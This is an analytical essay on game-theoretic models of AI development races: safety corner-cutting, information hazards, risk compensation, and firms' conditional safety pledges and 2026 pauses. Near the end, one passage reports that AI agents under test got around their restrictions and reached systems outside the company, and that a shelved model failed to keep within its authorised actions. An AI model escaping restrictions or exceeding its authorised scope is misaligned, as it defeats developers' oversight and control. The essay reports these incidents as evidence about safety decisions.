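When capabilities are public, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is above e, we add (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) to that expression, because a larger lead can't make a leader safer once it is already completely safe.

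| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if nobody knows anything | Risk if each knows its own capability | Risk if all capabilities are public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The figures in the top row, where e = 1, are easy to check. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by one-third on average, so with public information the leader's safety level averages one-third. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The larger of the two numbers averages two-thirds, so the leader's safety level again averages one-third.

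These percentages are useful for comparing one situation with another, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody has measured e or μ for a real race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) cautiously wrote in the journal version of *Racing to the precipice* that the results would point to ways of making AI safer if they held up in more realistic models.

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in all three cases. With public capabilities, this is because the best two teams are closer together, on average, when there are more teams. The average gap between them is μ/(n + 1), so it falls from μ/3 to μ/6. Bostrom later used similar reasoning about publishing AI code and research. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, and more of them can keep up with the leader.

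Halving enmity also lowers the risk in every case, and eliminates it when teams have no information. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology and agreeing on common aims. Bostrom adds that competitors could own shares in one another, so each still gains something if another wins.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, model a similar idea, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose the winner of a two-team race gives half its prize to good causes, and each team values donated money 60% as much as money it keeps. Under their formula, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.625. If μ is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk falls from 50% to 20%. Each team's average payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even though the winner gives away half the prize, because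 there is much more likely to be a prize.

Doubling μ helps too, because cutting corners then makes less difference to who wins. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, because it depends on the technology, but they suggested steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little reward. Reducing how much precautions hold a team back has the same effect. If complete safety took half a point off a team's score instead of one, teams would behave as if μ had doubled.

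### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is weak and needs to gamble on safety, or whether a rival is right behind it. So it chooses a safety level that suits the average case. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety. If teams know only their own capabilities, weak ones gamble, and the risk rises to 33%. If they also know their rivals' capabilities, even strong teams cut corners when a rival is close, and the risk reaches 42%. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, which means harm caused by true information.

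The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know only their own or everyone's. Which of the last two cases is safer depends on the model's other parameters. At the highest enmity, making private capabilities public never lowers the risk. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, making capabilities public lowers the risk from 56% to 42% if μ is 1, but raises it from 19% to 23% if μ is 2.

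When capability matters a great deal, secrecy is much safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, one close rival is enough to make the leader cut corners. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1% when capabilities are private and 10% when they are public.

Today's race is probably closest to the version of the model in which capabilities are public. Anyone can compare the test scores of the leading AI systems, but some systems are unreleased, so each company knows less about its rivals than it would in that version.

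In the model, only information about capability does harm. Teams don't need to hide how careful they are, because in equilibrium each team already predicts its rivals' safety levels correctly. Bostrom thinks openness about safety techniques is clearly good if it doesn't reveal too much else. He calls the effect of openness about capabilities "mixed", since it may speed up the race but also helps society prepare.

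Secrecy about capabilities can do harm that the model leaves out. Armstrong and colleagues note that it can make it harder for teams to trust one another, and so to reach an agreement. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to encourage secrecy anyway, and worry that secrecy would hinder public debate about the risks.

### Merging teams and agreeing to be careful

Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. More teams can be safer in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because they are less likely to all be weak. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five. But they don't recommend splitting teams up, except in very specific situations, because the separated teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

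Safety also depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have public capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.1 ahead, so its safety level is 0.1. If the top two merge and the new team is as capable as the better of them, the gap and the safety level both rise to 0.4. But if the bottom two merge and reach 0.9 by pooling their talent, the gap disappears and the winner takes no precautions. Fewer teams are safer on average, but a merger that creates a close second can reduce safety.

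Teams could also stay separate but agree to take more care than they would in equilibrium. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility for especially dangerous situations, such as when μ is low, but don't work out what such an agreement would require.

For example, in a two-team race with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, each team has a 50% chance of winning in equilibrium, and the winner's system has a 50% chance of working. Each team's average payoff is therefore 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would average 0.5.

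If one team kept the agreement, the other would do best by secretly lowering its safety level to about 0.82. It would then win two-thirds of the time, and its payoff would rise from 0.5 to about 0.544, while the honest team's would fall to 0.33. If cheating were sure to be caught, any penalty above 0.044 would deter it, which is less than a tenth of each team's payoff under the agreement. But a developer that goes from complete safety to 0.82 still looks very careful, so outsiders may find the change much harder to notice than if it dropped its precautions altogether.

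### What the results depend on

In the model, each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching the equilibrium through a series of small safety cuts, each a response to the last, but they calculate only the equilibrium itself. In a real race, developers have many chances to stop before they reach it. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models firms that can stop, finds that these firms face a kind of assurance game when the danger is high compared with the profits.

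The result about information depends heavily on the assumption that teams choose only once. Under that assumption, a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by cutting corners. In a longer race, it could also use what it learns to check whether the rival is keeping a promise. And a team that found out its own system was becoming powerful might get worried and slow down.

The model also assumes that the highest score always wins. In practice, luck plays a part in research, so a tiny advantage may not be worth much risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model and find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when small leads usually decide the race. Publishing capabilities therefore does not necessarily make a race more dangerous. Enmity still does in their version, so that finding is more robust.

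The model assumes a single winner, which makes it too optimistic in one respect. If several developers release powerful systems, any of them could cause a disaster. If two systems each have a safety level of 0.8 and fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 36%, compared with 20% for a single system. Each developer also has less reason to be careful, because its precautions don't reduce the risk from the other's system.

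The model also treats each team's capability as fixed. Teams can't raise money, buy more chips or steal a rival's work, so a laggard can catch up only by cutting corners. If a laggard could also catch up by spending more, the leader's lead might not last long enough for it to use the time on safety. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

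In the model, all teams suffer equally from a disaster and have the same enmity. Real developers may differ on both. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the leader may find it rational to pause while the laggard still prefers to race. A team that minds disaster less will cut more corners, which pushes more careful rivals to cut some too.

Researchers also disagree about whether fear of disaster slows a race. In the Armstrong model it does, because a worse disaster lowers e. If a company values winning at 100, a rival's win at 10 and a disaster at 0, e is 0.9, but if it values a disaster at −100 instead, e drops to 0.45. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that players race however bad the disaster would be, because in its model the cost of disaster is the same for every player and cancels out when each compares waiting with going ahead. The cost doesn't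 cancel out in the Armstrong model, because a team that takes fewer precautions makes disaster more likely if it wins. Which model fits better depends on whether a developer believes that its own care makes a difference or that somebody else will cause the disaster anyway.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that more safety always means less speed. Bostrom gives two examples where it would: developers may be able to add some controls only after the rest of the system is finished, or a safe system might run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. But customers want AI systems that do what they are told, and a company that causes an accident may lose business, so developers would take some precautions even without rivals.

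If teams could reach 0.5 on the safety scale without losing speed, none would go below it. With five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, the risk would fall from 80% to 50%. With two teams it would stay at 50%, because they were already choosing 0.5. Competition would still discourage precautions that slow a team down, and those may matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

Finally, every team in the model knows exactly how safe its system is. Rendall and colleagues expect that even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and a race favours whichever of them is most optimistic. Suppose two teams with μ = 1 both aim for a safety level of 0.8, but one misjudges the danger and takes precautions actually worth only 0.4. Because it has taken fewer precautions, it wins 82% of the time, and the chance of disaster rises from 20% to 53%.

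## What later models add

Researchers have since changed several of the 2013 model's assumptions, and some of its conclusions don't survive.

### When a disaster hits everyone equally

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which holds that the size of a shared disaster doesn't deter racers, is about a developer deciding whether to deploy AGI before its rival does. Let V be the value of a working AGI, π (pi) the chance that it works safely, D what each side loses in a disaster, and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, a developer that deploys first can expect

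πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and one that lets its rival deploy first can expect

−(1 − π)D.

The expected loss from a disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when the developer compares them. Going first is better than going second whenever πV exceeds I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, suppose AGI has a 50% chance of working safely, a disaster would cost each side 100, and deploying costs 5. The developer would rather go first than second if AGI is worth more than 10, but it would expect to gain from deploying only if AGI were worth more than 110. If AGI is worth 50, the developer can expect −30 from going first and −50 from going second, so it goes first even though it expects to lose. The paper calls the range between 10 and 110 the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes this region larger. If a disaster would cost each side 200, the top of the range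 rises to 210 and the bottom stays at 10.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. Both sides would then get 0, which is much better than −30. A developer that waits can't cause a disaster itself, so it suffers one only if its rival goes ahead. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the developer waits. Waiting is then worth −q(1 − π)D, and deploying is better only if

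πV − I > (1 − q)(1 − π)D.

If AGI is worth 50, the developer should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to deploy. If the harm from a disaster is 200, that threshold rises to 80%. The size of the disaster is irrelevant to the decision only if the rival is certain to deploy.

*Strategic Preemption* assumes that the rival accelerates, because it is about a race that has already begun. It contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. Waiting is then worth about 0, and the fear of retaliation deters an attack. The argument that AGI is different therefore depends on a belief about what rivals would do that can't be derived from the algebra.

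The same belief affects what would happen after a "warning shot", a serious AI accident short of a global catastrophe. The paper predicts that such an accident wouldn't slow the race by itself, since it would only raise each side's estimate of D. But if rivals might hold back, a higher D makes deploying less attractive. The accident might also lead each side to expect more caution from the other.

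Fear of disaster can even speed up a race if each developer thinks it is the more careful one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of working safely and its rival's has a 45% chance. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, going first reduces the developer's expected loss by 5. That reduction covers the whole cost of deploying, so the developer would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival go first. The paper calls this incentive the "saviour premium". If the developer instead thought its rival's AGI was five percentage points safer than its own, it would go first only if AGI were worth more than 20.

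The paper suggests a penalty for whoever deploys an unsafe system. The penalty wouldn't cancel out, because the rival wouldn't pay it. To make a developer fully account for both sides' losses, it would have to be 2D, or 200 in the example. The paper notes that nobody could put up a sum equal to twice the damage from a global catastrophe, though a smaller penalty would still help. Sharing the prize could also work, but the loser would have to get about 48% of it.

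### When both sides know the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) does allow for mutual restraint. In its model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, the extra danger lowers both countries' payoffs by c.

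Accelerating against a slower rival raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in an assurance game, where both can keep to a normal pace but can also get stuck accelerating.

Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a slower country has a 25% chance of winning. One country's expected payoffs are then:

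| | Rival keeps a normal pace | Rival accelerates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Keep a normal pace** | 60 | 40 − c |
| **Accelerate** | 80 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, c appears in both rows and cancels out, just as D did, so accelerating is better by 20 however great the danger is. But if the rival keeps a normal pace, accelerating is better only if c is below 20.

A greater danger therefore makes restraint easier in this model. When c is 30, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same, but when c is 100, a one-in-five chance is enough.

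Two governments that both recognise the danger may still race if each thinks the other underestimates it. Suppose both put c at 30, but each believes that the other puts it at 10. A country that puts c at 10 does best by accelerating, regardless of what its rival does. Each government therefore expects the other to accelerate, and accelerates too.

Suppose A then finds out that B puts c at 30, but thinks that B still misjudges A. A will expect B to accelerate in self-defence, so A should accelerate too. To get out of this, the governments need common knowledge of the danger, meaning that each knows about it, knows that the other knows, knows that the other knows this, and so on. A joint public statement could help create common knowledge, which two secret intelligence reports could not do.

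Common knowledge doesn't guarantee restraint, though. If both governments know that c is only 10, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If they know it is 30, each still needs some assurance that the other will hold back, which is why Abraham and colleagues stress the need for ways to check whether the other is doing so.

Abraham and colleagues assume that one country accelerating is as dangerous as both doing so. They mention that changing this assumption could change the game, and in the example it does. Suppose the danger lowers each country's payoff by 30 if one country accelerates and by 60 if both do. Against an accelerating rival, a country now gets 10 by keeping a normal pace and 0 by accelerating. Keeping a normal pace is better whatever the rival does, so neither country has a reason to race.

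The claim that the danger cancels out therefore assumes that the rival will go ahead anyway and that joining the race adds no danger. The second assumption may hold if the first AGI determines the outcome, but it is less plausible if each of two rushed systems could cause a disaster.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries value coming first equally, which may not be true of the United States and China. Countries that value it differently could still race, though, because once one accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, even if it has only a little to gain from coming first.

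### When the race goes on for many rounds

Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round. Suppose both countries promise to keep a normal pace, but to permanently accelerate if the other ever accelerates. For simplicity, suppose each earns the same from ordinary AI products until AGI arrives, however fast it works.

With the figures above, a country that keeps its promise expects 60. If it breaks the promise, it expects 60 − c + 20a, where a is the chance that AGI arrives in that round. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it bears the extra danger whenever AGI arrives. If c is 10, which would be a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, a country that cheats expects 52 when a is 10% and 66 when a is 80%, and keeping the promise is better as long as a is below 50%.

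An agreement should therefore be easier to keep while AGI still seems far off. How quickly each side can detect cheating also matters. If detecting it takes a year instead of a month, AGI is more likely to arrive before the rival can respond.

Evolutionary models drop the assumption that racers work out the best strategy in advance. Players follow simple rules, and the rules with higher payoffs spread because other players copy them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses such a model to interpret an experiment with people. In each round, each of two players moves forward one step by working safely or one and a half by working unsafely. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback, and the risk rises with the share of rounds in which that player worked unsafely. If the maximum risk is 60%, for example, a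 player who worked unsafely in half the rounds has a 30% chance of a setback.

Each player in the model either always works safely, always works unsafely, or responds to what the rival did in the previous round. Those who respond may start safely or unsafely. If responding means copying the rival's last move, two responding players who start the same way will keep working that way, and two who start differently will take turns working unsafely.

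When players strongly favour rules that earn more, the most successful rule depends on the maximum risk. At 10%, always working unsafely does best. At 60%, the best rule is to start unsafely and then respond to the rival, and at 90% it is to start safely and then respond to the rival. The danger deters players here, unlike in the suicide region, because the unsafe player bears it alone.

Han and colleagues have used models of this kind to study how regulation affects unsafe behaviour. A rough calculation shows why regulation could help or do harm, depending on the risk of a setback. Suppose a project's value equals the progress it makes, and a setback destroys it. At a 10% risk, always working unsafely yields on average 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as much as working safely, so a rule requiring safe work would reduce value. At 60%, unsafe work yields only 0.6 times as much, but players still start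 out working unsafely, so the same rule would help. At 90%, more players are already starting out safely, so the rule would add less. If a setback also harms outsiders, regulation becomes worthwhile at a lower risk.

These results come from a simplified world. Fernández Domingos and Han's model fits their experiment best when success has only a weak effect on which rules spread. Players then use a mixture of rules, so real people may not settle on one winning rule at each level of risk. The model also covers risks that fall on the player who takes them, while the worst dangers from AGI would fall on others too.

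### When luck helps decide the winner

Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part in a race between two states, so the higher score doesn't always win. If one state's score is d higher than the other's, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)),

where exp is the exponential function and m, which they call decisiveness, measures how much a lead counts. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50.

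Luck makes a close race less dangerous. Suppose two states have the same capability, know this, and both choose safety level s. If one cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by mε/4. As before, winning instead of losing is worth es, where e is enmity, so the state gains mεes/4. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal when s = 2/(em), so both states choose this level, or complete safety if 2/(em) is more than 1.

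At the highest enmity (e = 1), tied states choose a safety level of 0.2 if m is 10 and complete safety if m is 2. In the 2013 model, they would take no precautions.

Public information becomes less dangerous when luck matters more, because it does harm mainly by showing close rivals that they are close, and luck makes close rivals much more careful. Secret races benefit less from luck, because their danger comes from weak states that gamble in case their rival is weak too. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. When m is 6, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

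Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible Soviet openness might have prevented this. But the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in full public view, and that made the United States hurry too. These cases show that the model's logic is plausible, but they don't test it, because they are better evidence of how fast the two countries built things than of how much safety they gave up.

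Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much a small lead was worth. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what was required. If AI follows the same path, publishing capabilities could help early on but be dangerous near the end.

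Emery-Xu and colleagues also calculate how much less careful both teams become if the loser's system can cause a disaster too. In the earlier case of two teams with e = 1, μ = 1, no luck and no information, the chance of disaster was 50%. If the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's, both teams halve their safety level and the chance rises to 75%.

The model assumes that everyone knows the value of m. Real developers may disagree about how much a small lead is worth. A developer that thinks a small lead is worth little may still cut corners if it believes its rival values the lead more.

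### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Making a dangerous technology safer can increase the total risk, because people who had been too afraid to use it may start. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may drive faster. This effect is called risk compensation, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* shows how strong it could be in a race between two states.

Each state in the model has one of three levels of knowledge. In every round, it can use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version if it has one, or wait. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race, but a state that has just learned to build one is more likely to cause a disaster with it. At the third level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe and sure to work.

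In one example, the leader is at level two, the laggard is at level one, and each has a 25% chance per round of moving up a level. Enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. The leader's weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used. The states' behaviour depends on r, the corresponding chance for the most powerful version each can build:

- If r is below about 17%, both use their most powerful version straight away.
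- If r is between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits and the leader uses its weaker version. If the laggard catches up, both switch to their most powerful version.
- If r is above about 20%, both wait, and use the weaker version only if they draw level.

With *Safety Not Guaranteed*'s figures, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4% when r is 21% and both states are too frightened to use the most powerful version. When r is 15%, the chance is about 16%. Making that version safer by six percentage points would therefore make a disaster four times as likely. Even if researchers got r down to 5%, the total risk would be about 5%, still slightly higher than when r was 21%.

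The same thing can happen in Abraham and colleagues' model. If c is 30 and both countries hold back, each gets 60. If safety research then reduces c to 10, both accelerate and each gets 50. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, lowering the maximum risk from 90% to 10% also favours players who are always unsafe. The three models have different rules, but in each of them the players had been holding back out of fear.

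Safety research is more clearly useful when fear of the danger isn't restraining developers. Hostile rivals may use their most powerful technology however dangerous it is, in which case making it safer simply reduces the risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, rivals are more likely to do this when enmity is higher. Fear also won't restrain a developer that doesn't realise how dangerous its system is, but the model leaves this case out because its states know the risks exactly.

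The paper gives the example of fully autonomous weapons, which major militaries had held back from using for fear of terrible mistakes. A partial improvement in safety might persuade them that the weapons were safe enough. The paper suggests that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety methods until the methods greatly reduce the risk, or work on making less powerful systems safer so that states will choose those instead. This advice would be hard to follow, since researchers rarely know how close a developer is to deploying a system. The calculations also assume that the states settle on the least dangerous of their possible equilibria. If they were already in a worse one, the same safety improvement might do no harm.

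### Where the models agree and disagree

The most consistent finding across the models is that narrowing the gap between winning and losing helps. It lowers the risk in the 2013 model, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' version and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Abraham and colleagues find that it makes restraint easier, and *Strategic Preemption* finds that it delays deployment. Other measures can help or do harm.

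A longer lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but may make the laggard desperate. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is hostile and fairly capable uses risky technology because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can use an equally powerful version more safely, so the total risk falls. If the laggard is weak or not very hostile, its catching up raises the risk. A government therefore needs to know a good deal about its rival to tell whether extending its lead will make the race safer. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) consider a pact in which the leader shares knowledge with the laggard in return for restraint.

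Having fewer racers usually helps, partly because each extra racer raises the chance that someone deploys. In the suicide-region example, a developer with AGI worth 50 waits if it has one rival with a 20% chance of deploying. With five such rivals, the chance that at least one deploys is 67%, so the developer deploys first.

The racers' relative positions matter as well as their number. In a race between three states, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that having one leader and two laggards is safest if enmity is low or the laggards' technology is poor. If enmity is high and the laggards' technology is good, a three-way tie is safest.

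| Lever | When it lowers the risk | When it fails or raises the risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More information about rivals | Luck matters a lot, so knowing who is ahead discourages weak states from gambling (Emery-Xu and colleagues). The danger is great enough for restraint, and each side can see that the other is holding back (Abraham and colleagues). | Small leads decide the race and rivals learn that they are close (Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues). A laggard learns that its rival is about to deploy (*Strategic Preemption*). |
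| Better safety methods | Precautions slow a team down less (Armstrong and colleagues). Hostile rivals would use the technology anyway (*Safety Not Guaranteed*). | Fear was holding racers back, and a partial improvement removes it (*Safety Not Guaranteed*; the same follows from Abraham and colleagues' payoffs). |
| Fewer racers | In most cases, because leads are longer and each team is more likely to be the one whose precautions matter (Armstrong and colleagues). | A merger creates a close second (Armstrong and colleagues' model). One rival is already certain to deploy (*Strategic Preemption*). |
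| A longer lead | The leader knows it has time to be careful (Armstrong and colleagues; *Strategic Preemption*). The laggard is too weak, or not hostile enough, to gamble (*Safety Not Guaranteed*). | The laggard is hostile and capable enough to gamble on risky technology (*Safety Not Guaranteed*). |

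## Whether competitors do cut corners

The models assume that racers respond to incentives in certain ways, but real people and companies may not. An experiment with volunteers tests this assumption directly. The conduct of AI companies in 2025 and 2026 provides further evidence, though it is harder to interpret.

### Volunteers in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their experiment between June 2024 and July 2025, of whom 340 finished. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company developing a new technology. The game had the same rules as their evolutionary model, in which unsafe work moves a player half a step further per round than safe work but raises the risk of a setback. After each round, each player saw what the other had chosen and who was ahead. Each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted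 nine rounds on average.

Players earned a little in each round, in units worth 2p:

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Work safely** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Work unsafely** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end also won 100 units, or 50 each for a tie. A setback made a winning or tied player lose everything earned in the race. The risk of a setback was highest for a player who always worked unsafely, at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the pair.

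These rules made even a tiny lead valuable. Suppose the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always works safely. A player who also works safely in every round ties and gets 59 units. A player who works unsafely in one round finishes half a step ahead. Even if the maximum risk is 90%, one unsafe round in nine means only a 10% chance of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, and the rival gets 8.6.

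So it isn't surprising that people often worked unsafely. From the second round on, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly predicted more care at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They also thought a taste for gambling might matter, so before the race they had each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice didn't predict who worked unsafely.

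Even the difference between 64% and 56% is doubtful. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results had surprised them, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. When they controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

The best predictor of unsafe work was the rival's previous choice. After a rival worked unsafely, a player's odds of working unsafely were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. A player who would otherwise work unsafely half the time would do so about 65% to 70% of the time. But in the type of analysis planned in advance, the odds were only 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. That analysis lets each pair have its own general level of unsafe work, so if two players settle into working unsafely, some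 of this is counted as part of the pair's general level instead of as an effect of the rival's latest choice.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has weaker evidence for the claim in its title. When both players had worked safely in the previous round, being one step further ahead reduced a player's odds of working unsafely by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another that left out what players had done in the first round. When a player had just worked unsafely while their rival worked safely, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe work.

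The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to work unsafely. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could earn more in each remaining round by working unsafely, at no risk. In a real race, though, a company in last place can still cause a disaster.

### What the game can say about companies

The experiment had no comparison group that worked alone or for a smaller prize, so it can't show how much of the unsafe work was due to competition. The findings about rivals' choices and race position came from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han thought of after their predictions had failed. They call these findings exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

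The people who run AI companies have far more at stake than a few pounds. They have lawyers and reputations to think about, which might make them more careful than the volunteers. But they might also be less careful, because others would bear most of the harm.

Players could also see exactly how careful their rival had been. AI companies can see when a rival releases a model, but usually not how well the rival tested it. A company might therefore respond to a fast release by cutting its own testing, even if the rival had been careful.

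The finding most likely to apply outside the game is that people copy their rivals. Many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma have found the same thing, so the finding doesn't depend on this one study. It suggests that if one developer cuts corners, others could follow, but it provides little evidence of how often a developer cuts corners first.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Since 2023, frontier developers have published policies that name dangerous abilities to test for and the safeguards that a model with those abilities would need. Some of these policies have allowed exceptions based on what rivals do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let itself adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge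 that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had a similar exception at the time, on the grounds that if another company was already putting the world at serious risk, Anthropic would add little risk by lowering its own safeguards.

This is close to the reasoning in *Strategic Preemption*, where the danger doesn't affect the decision because the rival will go ahead anyway. It makes some sense for a single company, because refusing to sell a model no more dangerous than one already on the market costs money and may protect nobody. But if every company has such an exception, one careless company can give all the others permission to lower their safeguards.

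In February 2026 Anthropic went further and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The 2013 model similarly predicts that, when capabilities are public, a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

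Anthropic's new policy is probably the clearest sign that rivalry affects safety decisions, because it makes the company's caution depend on its competitors' position. But it only describes what Anthropic would do, and doesn't show that the company has gone ahead with something it considered unsafe.

Other pledges have weakened without any obvious connection to rivals. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, including warning tests for it, before it reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections. By then its policy described the fourth level in general terms but didn't include the detailed warning tests, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic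 had disclosed the change only in a marked-up document linked from its list of policy revisions.

A company may have good reasons to revise a pledge that have nothing to do with its rivals. Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI companies should treat safety policies as they treat products, by releasing an early version and then improving it. Thorough research on the risks could take decades, so early commitments will be vague and some will turn out to be mistaken. He suggests that critics should judge a policy less by its rigor and more by how often the company revises it and whether the company resolves the questions it left open. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, so he isn't a neutral judge of its revisions.

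If companies were only learning from experience, we would expect them to tighten some commitments and loosen others. A long run of changes that all made it easier to release models would be more suspicious. The public record includes both tightening and loosening.

### Pauses and delays

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed themselves down. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", according to OpenAI. It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that the model hadn't reliably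 kept to what it was authorised to do.

These pauses followed incidents in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing or training got around their restrictions and reached computer systems outside the company. A developer that has just watched its own systems do this has a reason to slow down, regardless of what its rivals are doing. The pauses suggest that strong evidence of danger can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks. They are weaker evidence of how careful a company is before anything has gone wrong.

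On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its head, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead.

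Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. But a company can use a model in its own research without releasing it, and that use could matter more for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model work on making future models more capable, though it exempts safety work.

Rivals kept going. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and said that the last one ranked first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, a manager at Google, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. The four releases show that a company that pauses can't count on the others to wait. They don't show that Google cut corners, or that it sped up because others had slowed down, since it may have planned the releases long before.

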